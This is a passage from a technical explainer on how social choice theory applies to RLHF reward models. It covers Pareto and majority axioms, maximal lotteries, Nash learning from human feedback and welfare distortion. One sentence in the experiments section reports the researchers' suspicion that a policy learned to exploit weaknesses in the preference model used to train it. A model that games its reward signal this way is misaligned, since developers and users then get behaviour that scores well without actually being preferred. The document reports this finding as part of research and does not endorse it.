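| Corner that the rule ranks above M | Five voters' orders of the corners |
|---|---|
| P | QPRS, RPQS, RQSP, SPQR, SPQR |
| Q | PQRS, PQRS, RQSP, RQSP, SPQR |
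| R | PQRS, PQRS, QRSP, QRSP, SPQR |
| S | PQRS, PQRS, QSPR, QSPR, RSPQ |

In the row for P, nobody puts P first, so all five voters prefer M to P. The same holds for Q, R and S in their own rows. A rule that uses only the verdicts can't distinguish the four rows. It goes against a unanimous preference in the row for whichever corner it ranks above M.

### A rule that respects both

Ge and colleagues' solution is *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. Besides the majority verdicts, the only other information it uses is which pairs are unanimous.

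1. Calculate each response's Copeland score, and list every pair on which all voters agree.
2. For first place, take the responses in order of Copeland score. For each, check whether some θ puts it first while respecting every unanimous pair. The first response to pass gets the place.
3. Keep that place fixed and fill second place from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on down to the last.

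Each check is a linear program, which looks for a θ that satisfies

θ·(x − y) ≥ 1

for every pair in which x has to come above y. The 1 only rules out ties, since stretching θ can widen any positive gap. Ten responses need at most 55 of these programs, and the number grows with the square of the number of responses.

With the voters in the table's first row, M has the highest Copeland score but can't come first. P and Q are next, with two wins each. If ties go in alphabetical order, P is considered before Q, but P can't come first either because the voters unanimously prefer M to P. Q can, and the final ranking is Q, M, P, R, S. With any of the other three rows, P comes first, although the majority verdicts are the same.

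The rule has four guarantees:

- It satisfies Pareto optimality.
- It satisfies pairwise majority consistency whenever the majority's ranking is available.
- A response that more than half the voters rank first comes first.
- If a voter moves the winning response up, it still wins.

It fails *separability*, which requires that if the rule produces the same ranking for two separate groups of voters, it also produces that ranking for the combined group. The linear version of Kemeny's rule, which picks the available ranking with the fewest disagreements, satisfies separability but not Pareto optimality. Kemeny's rule does satisfy Pareto optimality when every ranking is available.

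These guarantees assume that each voter's ranking is one that some θ produces. Otherwise there may be no θ that respects all the unanimous pairs, and the rule then can't fill even first place. The assumption is strong, because people don't literally judge answers by a weighted sum of the numbers in a language model.

The rule doesn't need complete rankings, and Ge and colleagues suggest estimating the majority preferences and unanimous pairs from samples. Samples can reasonably estimate majorities, but unanimity is harder. If 90% of people prefer x to y, five randomly chosen annotators will all choose x 59% of the time, and the rule will then treat the preference as unanimous. The guarantees also cover only the order of the responses. Many values of θ produce the same order with different gaps between the scores, and the chatbot's policy depends on those gaps.

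### Do larger models or better data help?

The trouble comes from restricting the reward model, and it can persist even when rewards are polynomials in the features, which can include squares and products up to some fixed degree. For every degree, Hollender and Kraiczy constructed responses and voters for which training violates both axioms.

In their example, two of the three voters want only more of the first feature, and the third wants only more of the second. Nearly all the responses lie along lines on which more of the first feature comes with much less of the second. A low total of the two features therefore usually means that the majority will like a response, and the best-fitting reward is close to *minus* that total. The last response added is a near-copy of another, with slightly more of both features. All three voters prefer the copy to the original, but it gets the lower score.

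This is a familiar failure in machine learning, where a model learns a pattern that holds only in the training data. Here it happens even though the loss includes the comparison the model gets wrong.

The number of responses in the example grows with the flexibility of the model, from 8 for polynomials of degree 2 to 112 for those of degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that Pareto optimality can fail for neural networks with one hidden layer, if the parameters have a suitable size limit. Their construction uses 27 responses for a layer of two units and about 1.5 million for a layer of a hundred. They conjecture that deeper networks and transformers (the type of network behind chatbots) have the same problem when they take fixed features as input.

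Changing the data works better. The direction of the difference between two responses determines which one each voter prefers, and its length affects how much the comparison counts in the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that if the differences in the training data cover all directions evenly and have the same length, a linear reward respects every unanimous preference, even between responses that nobody has compared. The result requires at least two voters to have different directions, and it covers Bradley–Terry and many similar losses.

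This holds by symmetry, because each voter's loss for a θ of a given length depends only on the angle between θ and that voter's weights. If θ misranks a pair on which all voters agree, another vector of the same length makes a smaller angle with every voter's weights, so it has a lower loss for all of them.

Covering all directions evenly isn't enough if the lengths of the differences still vary with direction. A developer can easily equalise the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before calculating the loss. Covering all directions evenly is harder and may require new comparisons, because a model's responses tend to differ much more in some ways than in others. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a developer could at best approximate even coverage, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons that would take.

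Pairwise majority consistency still fails with perfectly even data, though it may not be desirable here. If 51% of voters share one direction and 49% another, the axiom requires θ to follow the 51% exactly, and to switch completely if two voters in a hundred change sides. Many developers would prefer a θ between the two directions.

### A correction for each response

Nasipuri and colleagues keep the data fixed and ask how far a reward must depart from linearity to satisfy the axioms. They add a correction ε(x) to the linear score of each response x, making it θ·x + ε(x), and look for the smallest total correction. In the example with three responses at 0, 1 and 2, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 for the middle response rank it first.

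The search is a linear program that minimises Σ |ε(x)| subject to

θ·(x − y) + ε(x) − ε(y) ≥ η

for every pair in which x has to come above y. Here η is a small margin chosen in advance, and each weight in θ has to lie between −1 and 1. There are three versions of the program.

- LP1 includes all the unanimous pairs. It also includes the majority verdicts, but only if they contain no cycle. One cycle anywhere removes every majority verdict, so a Condorcet winner can fail to come first.
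- LP2 handles cycles by sorting the responses by how many majority contests they lose, then dropping only the verdicts that go against this order. It never drops a unanimous pair, since a response that everyone prefers to another loses fewer contests. A Condorcet winner loses none, so it comes first.
- LP3 also penalises θ for each required pair that it doesn't separate by η without the corrections. A number λ sets the weight of this penalty.

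All three satisfy Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency for any voters and any features. This result is weak on its own, because the corrections could produce any ranking even if θ were zero. It also covers only the responses in the training data. A new response has no correction, so its score depends on θ alone.

LP3 exists for this reason. In the paper's one-voter example, four responses have feature values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the voter ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3 from best to worst. LP2 gives the feature a slightly negative weight, which keeps the total correction to 3.03 but gets four of the six pairs wrong without the corrections. LP3 with λ = 30 gives it a positive weight, which raises the total correction to 4.95 but gets only two pairs wrong without them.

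For m responses, the total correction in LP2 is at most η · m²/4, because setting θ to zero and spacing the scores η apart achieves that. For LP3, the bound is (η + Δ√d) · m²/4 for any λ, where Δ is the greatest distance between two responses in a required pair. Nasipuri and colleagues construct cases that need at least half of η · m²/4 (rounding m²/4 down to a whole number), so no general bound could be much lower.

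They tested the method on simulated voters and on rankings collected with Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, which writes statements meant to find common ground in a group. In each ranking exercise, five people each ranked four statements on a topic. Each trial used 500 exercises, with 2,000 statements in total, and a separate model turned each statement into 768 features. The table gives the share of pairs that θ alone got wrong, for the full features and for compressed versions. "Majority" excludes the unanimous pairs.

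| Features | Unanimous pairs, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs, LP3 | Majority pairs, Bradley–Terry | Majority pairs, LP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |

With all 768 features, LP3 cut the total share of wrong pairs from 17.51% to 1.39%. This is a reduction of 16.12 percentage points, or about 92%, though the paper reports it as 16.12%. With 150 or 500 features, LP3 still did better on majority pairs but got more of the unanimous ones wrong. This is probably because LP3 gives a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote the same penalty, while Bradley–Terry training pushes harder to rank the unanimous pair correctly. A developer could fix that by giving unanimous pairs a larger λ.

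More importantly, the methods used these same comparisons to choose θ. The 500 exercises contain about 3,000 pairs, and 768 weights can fit many of them without capturing anything general about what people prefer. θ is meant for judging new statements, and the experiment doesn't show how often it would get those wrong. The Bradley–Terry fit also ran for at most 100 steps of a general-purpose optimiser and may have stopped before reaching its best θ.

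### How much this matters for large reward models

A developer can build a reward model by replacing the final layer of a trained language model with a linear scoring layer. If the developer trains only the new layer, the features stay fixed and Ge and colleagues' theorem applies directly. But training often changes the features too, so Halpern and colleagues call the linear model an "analytically convenient special case".

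Trained features could avoid the reversals above. In the one-voter example, training could move c further from b, which would give that comparison more weight. A model with billions of parameters may have enough freedom to fit nearly every comparison in its training data. None of the theorems rules this out, because in each one the features and model size are fixed before the responses are chosen to make the model fail. But fitting the training data doesn't guarantee that the model will respect people's preferences between responses that nobody has compared, and a large model can still learn a pattern like the one in the polynomial example.

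A reward model can fail to match people's preferences even with perfect features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* divides a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts, one from features that fail to distinguish responses and one from preferences that no set of scores can match. Condorcet's cycle causes the second kind of loss, but the conflict shows up only when the features are good enough to tell its three responses apart.

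Unlike majority preferences, unanimous preferences can't form a cycle when each voter has a consistent ranking. Large groups of annotators rarely agree unanimously, so violations are less common in ordinary RLHF. Hollender and Kraiczy think respecting unanimity matters more for methods like Constitutional AI, with each written principle treated as a voter. With three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, one response will often be better than another on all of them, and a reward model that prefers the worse response is then hard to defend.

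The size of the mistake matters too. In the example with six responses, c leads c′ by only 0.04. The last step of RLHF raises c's probability relative to c′ by about 4% when β is 1 and by about 46% when β is 10.

None of these papers measures how often a large reward model with trained features goes against a unanimous preference. A developer could easily test this by holding back pairs on which several annotators all agreed, training the model on the rest, and counting how many of the held-back pairs it ranks against the annotators' preference.

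## Can a randomised rule deal with majority cycles?

A reward model's scores can't represent a majority cycle, but a policy can choose at random among the responses in the cycle. A maximal lottery is one way to set the probabilities.

Suppose 20 annotators rank three answers.

| Annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | A | B | C |
| 5 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | B | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |

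The *majority margin* M(x, y) is the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. Among the 20 annotators, A beats B by 11 to 9, so M(A, B) is 0.1. B beats C by 12 to 8, a margin of 0.2, and C beats A by 13 to 7, a margin of 0.3. Borda ties B and C at 21 points, ahead of A's 18. Ranked pairs discards the narrowest majority and elects B, although 11 of the 20 annotators prefer A to B. Whichever single answer a rule picks here, a majority prefers one of the others.

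### The game behind the lottery

In a two-player game, each player names an answer without knowing the other's choice. The first player wins the margin of their answer over the second player's, and the second player loses the same amount, so the game is *zero-sum*. A player who always names B loses to an opponent who names A, so it is better to be unpredictable, as in rock-paper-scissors.

Let p(x) be the probability of naming x. A lottery is maximal if it at least breaks even on average against every answer y:

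Σ p(x)·M(x, y) ≥ 0

where the sum covers all answers x. It then at least breaks even against every other lottery too, since a lottery is only a mixture of answers. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists. A computer can find one by solving a linear program:

- maximise v
- subject to Σ p(x)·M(x, y) ≥ v for every y
- with Σ p(x) = 1 and every p(x) ≥ 0.

The highest possible v is always 0, because both players have the same options, so neither can have an advantage. The computing time is polynomial in the size of the table of margins, as *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) notes.

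For the 20 annotators, the solution is to choose A with probability 1/3, B with 1/2 and C with 1/6. The table shows each probability multiplied by that answer's margin against the opponent's answer.

| Opponent names | From A | From B | From C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |
| B | +0.033 | 0 | −0.033 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In a cycle of three answers, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. B gets the highest probability because C beats A by the widest margin and B beats C.

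Halpern and colleagues credit the idea to Germain Kreweras (1965) and its systematic development to Peter Fishburn (1984). Others have since rediscovered it under different names.

### What the rule satisfies and what it gives up

When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always chooses it. For the original five annotators, the winner is A, with or without B′. When there is no Condorcet winner, the lottery chooses only from the *Smith set*, the smallest group of answers whose members each beat every answer outside the group. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* gives the example of summaries of the French Revolution, where it may be that no single summary beats all the others, but there can still be a group of good ones that each beat all the rest.

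Two further axioms single out the rule:

- *Population-consistency*: if two separate groups of voters would each get the same lottery, they also get it when they combine.
- *Composition-consistency*: replacing an answer with a set of clones doesn't change the other answers' probabilities, and the rule divides the original answer's probability among the clones as if they were the only options.

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2016) proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that no deterministic rule satisfies both axioms, and that the only randomised rule that does is the one that returns the maximal lotteries. Their proof described a profile only by the share of voters with each ranking. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) extends the result to the standard setting with a finite number of individual voters.

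Random dictatorship fails composition-consistency. Suppose three annotators rank A, B′, B and two rank B, B′, A. Only the last two put a version of B first, and both choose B itself, so random dictatorship never chooses B′, although three of the five annotators prefer it to B.

*Jackpot!* also cites a theorem by Brandl and Brandt (2020), which shows that maximal lotteries are the only way to satisfy versions of Arrow's conditions for preferences over lotteries. The independence condition in this theorem concerns how the group compares two lotteries, so removing an answer can still change how often the others are chosen. Without C, the 20 annotators would get A every time, but with C available they get B more often than A. The group's preferences can also form a cycle, so the theorem avoids Arrow's impossibility partly by dropping his requirement that the result be a ranking.

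The rule violates monotonicity, the principle that extra support can't hurt an answer. Suppose one of the four annotators who rank C, B, A moves A above B. The margin of A over B rises to 0.2, and the lottery becomes A 2/7, B 3/7, C 2/7. A's probability falls from 33% to 29% despite the extra support. C's rises from 17% to 29%, so an annotator whose real ranking was still C, B, A would have gained by misreporting it.

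### Training a language model to play the game

A language model has too many possible responses for a linear program to handle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed a training method, NLHF, that approaches the same solution by playing the game repeatedly. NLHF replaces the reward model with a *preference model*, which takes a prompt and two responses and estimates the probability that a random person prefers the first. Unlike a reward model's scores, these probabilities can form a cycle.

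Two policies then compete, each trying to produce the response that people are more likely to prefer. The target is a *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching. Since M(x, y) equals 2·P(x beats y) − 1, this is the same game as before on a different scale. *Jackpot!* proves that the equilibrium policy for a prompt is a maximal lottery, even if indifferent annotators choose at random.

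Each step of training works as follows.

1. The current policy and an opponent each write a response to the same prompt.
2. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins.
3. If the probability is above one half, training makes the first response more likely, and if it is below one half, less likely. The usual penalty for leaving the starting model also applies.

In plain *self-play*, the opponent is the current policy itself, and training can cycle. If the policy mostly answers A, training shifts it towards C, which beats A. Once C is common, training shifts it towards B, and then back to A. In theory, averaging all the past policies solves this, but keeping many copies of a large model takes a lot of storage space. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, *Nash-MD*, uses a blend of the current policy and the starting model as the opponent. They proved that in an idealised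 version, where each response has its own adjustable probability, the latest policy converges to the equilibrium of the penalised game.

After T steps, the policy's distance from that equilibrium, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), is at most

8 / (τ²·(T + 1))

where τ is the strength of the penalty. With the values used in their experiments, τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, this bound is 12.5, which is too loose to guarantee much.

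### How the penalty changes the target

Write μ for the starting model. The penalty subtracts τ·KL(π, μ) from the payoff of a player who uses policy π. Munos and colleagues proved that the penalised game has exactly one equilibrium, which satisfies

π(y) ∝ μ(y) · exp(P(y beats π) / τ)

Here P(y beats π) is the probability that people prefer y to a response drawn from π. The starting model therefore affects the result, as it does in ordinary RLHF. Suppose the starting model gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With the 20 annotators, the equilibria for different penalties are as follows.

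| τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 10% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 64% | 10% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 31% | 44% | 25% |
| No penalty | 33% | 50% | 17% |

Weakening the penalty here pushes the policy towards the maximal lottery, which still varies its answers, whereas in ordinary RLHF it pushes the policy towards a single response. But when the penalty is strong, we can infer little from the axioms about what the chatbot will do. *Jackpot!* likens a pretrained model to a random dictatorship in which people have influence in proportion to how much text they wrote, so the penalty gives those writers a say alongside the annotators.

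### Experiments

Munos and colleagues tested NLHF on text summarisation, using about 93,000 human comparisons to train the preference model. They used small T5X-L models as policies and the much larger PaLM 2 Large to judge the results. All the trained policies beat the starting model at least 94% of the time. Their results against an RLHF baseline depended heavily on the opponent used in training.

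| Starting model's weight in the opponent | Win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% |
| 25% | 51.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% |
| 50% | 50.1% |
| 75% | 28.4% |
| 100% | 14.8% |

The margin of error is about 2.3 percentage points. The policy with a weight of 12.5% beat all 13 others in the comparison. Its narrowest win was 53% to 47%. The policy trained only against the starting model did badly against RLHF, and Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's weaknesses against that one opponent.

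They caution that the experiment doesn't show that NLHF is better than RLHF, since the two methods used different learned models and different penalties. No people judged the summaries. The experiment measured only how often one policy beat another, not whether the policies handled disagreement as the theory predicts.

*Jackpot!* tests that more directly, on a much simpler task. The language model Gemma 2 2B was asked for its favourite colour out of red, green and blue. The experiments used 2,048 artificial comparisons for each set of preferences. One copy of the model was trained with RLHF and another with *self-play preference optimisation*, a method from *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In this method, the policy writes several responses, and each gets a reward equal to its average chance of beating the others.

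In the first test, the preferences over the colours matched those over A, B and B′ in the running example. RLHF nearly always chose the Borda winner, and self-play nearly always chose the Condorcet winner. Without the third colour, both methods chose the majority's favourite. When the preferences formed an evenly balanced cycle, self-play chose each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF settled on one arbitrary colour.

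These results match the theory, but the test was an easy one for self-play. It used preference shares taken directly from the data instead of a learned preference model, and a tenth of each training batch was an even mix of the three colours, which stopped any colour from disappearing. Neither method included a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

More recent work has focused on making self-play stable. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple version converges with high probability even when responses share parameters, but also identifies a possible instability. To address this, it proposes a *proximal point* method, which solves a series of games, each with a penalty for moving far from the previous solution. It also applies a practical version, Nash Prox, to language models.

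### How common are cycles?

If majority preferences rarely form cycles, a maximal lottery will rarely give a different result from an ordinary Condorcet rule. With three annotators and three answers, 12 of the 216 possible preference profiles (5.6%) produce a majority cycle. More answers make cycles more likely.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, proved that with three or more annotators, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls towards zero. For n responses and m annotators, it is of the order

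n^(1 − m/⌈m/2⌉)

apart from logarithmic factors, where ⌈m/2⌉ is half of m, rounded up. With three annotators, four times as many responses roughly halve the chance of a winner.

Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models can't fully capture human preferences, which is a broader claim than their assumptions support. Their model gives each response a positive number and builds each annotator's ranking from the top down, choosing the next response with probability proportional to its number. The chance that a random annotator prefers x to y is x's number divided by the sum of x's and y's numbers, as in the Bradley–Terry model. A whole population like this has no majority cycles, and a reward model could represent its preferences perfectly. The cycles appear because a small panel judges many responses, some of which are nearly tied.

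A cycle among a thousand responses may also not matter, because it could involve three bad answers that all lose to a good one, or three wordings of the same good answer.

Measuring cycles among real annotators requires several people to judge every pair among at least three responses to the same prompt. A dataset with one judgment on one pair per prompt can't reveal them. Munos and colleagues' results provide weak evidence that cycles are infrequent. Their preference model, which could represent cycles, predicted human choices with about 78% accuracy, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size. Frequent cycles should have produced a larger gap, but the test used only high-confidence comparisons, which probably left out many of the close calls where cycles are most likely.

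The other clue is a cycle in the comparison of policies. PaLM 2 preferred RLHF to self-play 51.1% of the time, self-play to a policy built from averaged parameters 51.2% of the time, and that averaged policy to RLHF 51.0% of the time. All three leads are within the margin of error, so the cycle may be noise.

### Should a chatbot answer by lottery?

Chatbots already vary their answers, and nobody is likely to object to a lottery when the request is for a poem, but a lottery is harder to defend for medical advice. A developer who needs consistent answers can use ranked pairs or the Schulze rule instead, and accept that when there is a cycle, a majority will prefer some other answer to the one chosen.

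A more serious problem is that the lottery always picks the Condorcet winner when there is one. If 501 people prefer A to B and 499 prefer B to A, the chatbot always answers A, and if two people change sides, it always answers B. Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF reacts less sharply than RLHF to small changes in the population, but their example has three groups of nearly equal size whose preferences form a cycle, so changing the sizes slightly moves each probability only slightly. A cycle needs at least three answers, so their example doesn't apply to a choice between two.

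Liu and colleagues say that NLHF can preserve minority preferences, because without ties it gives at least three different responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner. Those three responses could all be wordings of the majority's answer. Even when they differ in substance, their probabilities needn't match their support. Among the 20 annotators, C has the most first places, with 8, but comes out only a sixth of the time. B has the fewest, with 5, and comes out half the time. (The rule does have a strong guarantee about average welfare, according to Halpern and colleagues.)

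Halpern and colleagues point out that near-copies of an answer can also change a maximal lottery, however close they are to the original, though exact copies don't. Suppose A beats B by 501 to 499, and the developer adds A′, a near-copy of A that beats A by 501 to 499 but loses to B by the same margin. The three answers now form a cycle with equal margins, so B's probability rises from zero to a third. This requires very close votes, which paraphrases tend to produce.

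Finally, training takes more computation. A reward model scores eight responses in eight evaluations, while comparing every pair with a preference model takes 28. Generating a response from Nash-MD's blended opponent requires running both the current policy and the starting model for every word or part of a word. Combining the two models one piece at a time also gives a slightly different distribution from the blend in the convergence proof, and Munos and colleagues leave open what effect this has.

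That disadvantage may be smaller if the developer collects feedback over several rounds. A reward model's scores depend on which responses annotators compared, so the developer may have to relearn the scores as the policy changes. A preference model estimates the preference between each pair of responses directly, so in principle the developer can keep it and add new comparisons.

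## How much welfare is lost when people only compare?

Comparisons can lose welfare because they record which response a person prefers but not by how much. Suppose 51% of people value response x at 0.1 and response y at 0, while the other 49% value x at 0 and y at 1. If everyone picks the response they value more, x wins by 51 to 49, and Borda, Copeland and the maximal lottery all choose it. But the average value of y is 0.49, about 9.6 times the average of 0.051 for x.

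### Three measures of welfare

A *welfare function* combines everyone's utilities into one measure of how good an outcome is. *Utilitarian* welfare is the sum or average of the utilities, *Nash* welfare is their product, and *maximin* welfare is the utility of the worst-off person.

Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives everyone a utility of 2 with one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. Utilitarian welfare is the same for both. With two people, the first response has higher Nash welfare (4 versus 3) and is also better under maximin (a minimum utility of 2 versus 1).

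The best policy also depends on which of the three measures is used. In the opening example, utilitarian welfare is highest if the chatbot always answers y. If Nash and maximin welfare are calculated from each person's average utility over many answers, Nash welfare is highest when the chatbot answers x 51% of the time, and maximin welfare is highest when it answers x 91% of the time. The maximin figure is so high because x's supporters gain little from each x answer and need many of them to catch up.

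Maximizing Nash welfare would still give 51% if x's supporters valued it at 0.5 or at 10. Multiplying one person's utilities by ten multiplies every policy's product of utilities by ten, so the best policy stays the same. Nash welfare therefore doesn't require a common unit of utility, only a zero point for each person.

### Harsanyi's case for adding

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for the utilitarian measure in 1955. His theorem makes three assumptions:

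- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility.
- The group's preferences satisfy them too.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the group.

The three assumptions imply that the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities. The third makes the group's utility depend only on the individual utilities. The first two make a fair coin toss between two outcomes worth the average of the two, both to each person and to the group. The function that turns individual utilities into the group's utility therefore takes midpoints to midpoints, and any such function is a weighted sum plus a constant.

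The second assumption is controversial. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients who would benefit equally. The economist Peter Diamond argued that tossing a coin is better than giving the dose to the first patient, because the toss gives the second a fair chance. A weighted sum can't rank the coin toss above both ways of giving the dose outright. Nash and maximin welfare can, if they are calculated from each patient's expected utility.

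The theorem also does not determine the weights. Doubling all of one person's utilities and halving that person's weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged, so the theorem can't be used to decide whether one person's gain outweighs another's loss. Harsanyi thought people could make such comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's position. Amartya Sen and later John Weymark doubted that utilities derived from lotteries measure wellbeing at all. Most work on welfare in AI training avoids the dispute by assuming a common scale.

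### The classical bounds

In 2006, Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion, the worst-case ratio between the best attainable welfare and the welfare a voting rule achieves. In the standard version, welfare is the voters' average utility, and each voter's utilities for the options are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Borda then has infinite distortion, as does every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner. In the earlier profile, three voters rank four answers P, M, Q, R; Q, M, P, R; and R, M, P, Q. M is the Condorcet winner and has the highest Borda score. But if each voter values their favourite at 1 and everything else at 0, M has a total value of 0, while each of the other answers has a total value of 1.

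Plurality does better, with a distortion of at most m² for m alternatives, or 100 for ten responses. At least 1/m of voters rank the winner first, and each of them must value it at 1/m or more because a voter's utilities sum to 1. The winner's average utility is therefore at least 1/m², while no alternative can average more than 1. No deterministic rule can improve on m² by more than a constant factor, and even for randomised rules the distortion must grow at least in proportion to √m.

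These results support a rule that few social choice theorists like, which Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, regard as a drawback of the framework. Many researchers now assume instead that voters and alternatives are points in a space and that people prefer closer alternatives, which gives many ordinary rules a constant distortion. But this implies that if two people like x and one of them also likes y, the other must like y too, which is strange to assume about chatbot answers.

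### What noise reveals

Gölz and colleagues drop the requirement that utilities add up to 1 and let each utility be anything from 0 to 1. They also assume that people choose with some randomness. A person with utilities u(x) and u(y) prefers x with probability

σ(κ·(u(x) − u(y)))

where σ is the Bradley–Terry curve and κ (β in the paper) measures how consistently people choose. If κ is 0, every choice is a coin toss. As κ grows, people become more likely to pick the response they value more, even when the difference is small. At 4.6, a person picks a response worth 1 over one worth 0 in 99% of cases, but picks one worth 0.1 over one worth 0 in only 61%.

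Weak preferences therefore produce less consistent choices than strong ones, so the choices contain some information about intensity. In the opening example with κ at 4.6, y wins 68% of the comparisons, because its supporters almost always choose it and x's supporters often don't choose x. The majority's preference, x, wins most comparisons only when κ is above about 39.

Some loss remains even with unlimited data. When each person makes one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

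D = κ / (4·(σ(κ) − ½))

which is close to κ/2 when κ is large. To see why, keep κ at 4.6 and suppose that 18.7% of people value response a at 1 and all the others at 0. The remaining 81.3% value a at 0 and each of the others at 0.1. Every comparison then splits evenly, so the data can't show which response is a. But a has an average utility of 0.187 and the others 0.081, so a rule that has to guess will usually get less than half of what was possible.

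The maximal lottery, which randomises so as to at least break even against every response, attains the bound exactly. Write U(x) for the average utility of x and ℓ for (σ(κ) − ½)/κ. Gölz and colleagues first show that

P(x beats y) − ½ ≤ κ·(U(x)/4 − ℓ·U(y))

because σ is steepest at zero, where its slope is 1/4, and flattens out as the gap grows. Now let y be the response with the highest average utility and draw x from the lottery. The left-hand side is at least zero on average, since the lottery breaks even. So the lottery's average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best possible, and 1/(4ℓ) is D.

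RLHF without a penalty chooses the Borda winner. The proof for Borda uses this kind of inequality twice, so the upper bound is D² instead of D.

| κ | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of the maximal lottery | Upper bound for RLHF without a penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 | 5.50 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Gölz and colleagues also prove that Borda's distortion is always above D, and at least about κ when κ is large, which makes its worst case at least about twice as bad as the maximal lottery's. The same bounds apply to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons. The top-ranked language model may give users much less welfare on average than a lower-ranked one.

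All these guarantees assume the same κ for everyone. An annotator in a hurry chooses less consistently, so in the data they look like someone who cares less.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

The RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model can prevent a policy from choosing the best response, so Gölz and colleagues compare each method with the best policy that stays equally close to that model. By this standard, Nash learning from human feedback, the training method based on maximal lotteries, still has a distortion of at most D. This holds for any starting model, any penalty strength and any choice of pairs to compare.

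For RLHF, the distortion can grow exponentially with κ. Suppose κ is 10 and there are three responses, a, b and c. Nearly everyone values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0, but 3 people in 10,000 value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. The starting model writes a and b equally often and almost never writes c, while nearly all of the comparisons involve c. The scores of a and b therefore depend on how often each beats c. Response b scores higher because it beats c 0.035% of the time, while a does so 0.027% of the time. The penalty for departing from the starting model stops the policy from moving to c, so it moves to b, although people value a over 300 times as much on average.

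This example needs extremely consistent annotators. With κ at 4.6, the same construction gives a ratio of only about 6. It also needs the compared responses to be very different from those the starting model writes, but developers often collect comparisons of the starting model's own responses. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case. They show that if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, RLHF's distortion has no upper limit, whatever the value of κ. This result may matter for Chatbot Arena, because it favours new and highly ranked models when picking pairs.

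A distortion bound also says nothing about who bears the loss, and Gölz and colleagues treat high average utility as necessary but not sufficient.

### Asking better questions

If the chance of choosing one response over another rose linearly with the gap in their utilities, the average win rate would reveal the average gap, and single comparisons would be enough. Halpern and colleagues note that if the relationship is not linear, two populations can have identical win rates but different average utilities, even with only two responses.

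A second comparison from the same person can help identify a response that a small group strongly prefers. In the population where every comparison splits evenly, suppose each person compares one response with two others. If a person's two choices are independent given their utilities, response a, which a small group strongly prefers, wins both comparisons 31% of the time, while any other response wins both 25% of the time.

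Halpern and colleagues describe two general results of this kind for linear social choice, one by Chidambaram and others, who assume Bradley–Terry choices, and one by Ge and others, who assume that people always pick the response they value more. In both models, one comparison per person can't show which of two responses is better under a more egalitarian welfare function, because an indifferent population produces the same even split as one divided between two strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough, under mild conditions, to recover the share of the population with each set of feature weights. A developer can then maximise any welfare function, including Nash or maximin.

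Asking people to choose the best of three responses also reveals more. In the same population, if the chance of choosing a response is proportional to exp(κ·u), people choose response a 38% of the time when it appears with two others, rather than the 33% of an even split. Cherapanamjeri and others proved more generally that best-of-three choices are enough to recover essentially everything about the distribution of utilities, again under structural conditions.

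Response times are a third source of information, because people tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. They are free to collect, but a developer would have to separate deciding time from reading time, because a long answer takes longer to read however easy the choice is.

These results concern what unlimited data could reveal, so they don't establish how many annotators a developer would need. Using two comparisons per person also requires recording who made them, which standard reward learning doesn't do. Gölz and colleagues show that extra comparisons don't improve the bound for Borda or maximal lotteries. The bound still applies to any rule under which a response that loses every majority contest gets no more than an equal share of the probability.

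### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, set out to maximise the welfare of the worst-off group of annotators. They begin with what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward. For a group that makes up a share s of the population, the distance between the parameters of the shared reward and those of the group's own reward is at least

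ε·(1 − s) / (4D)

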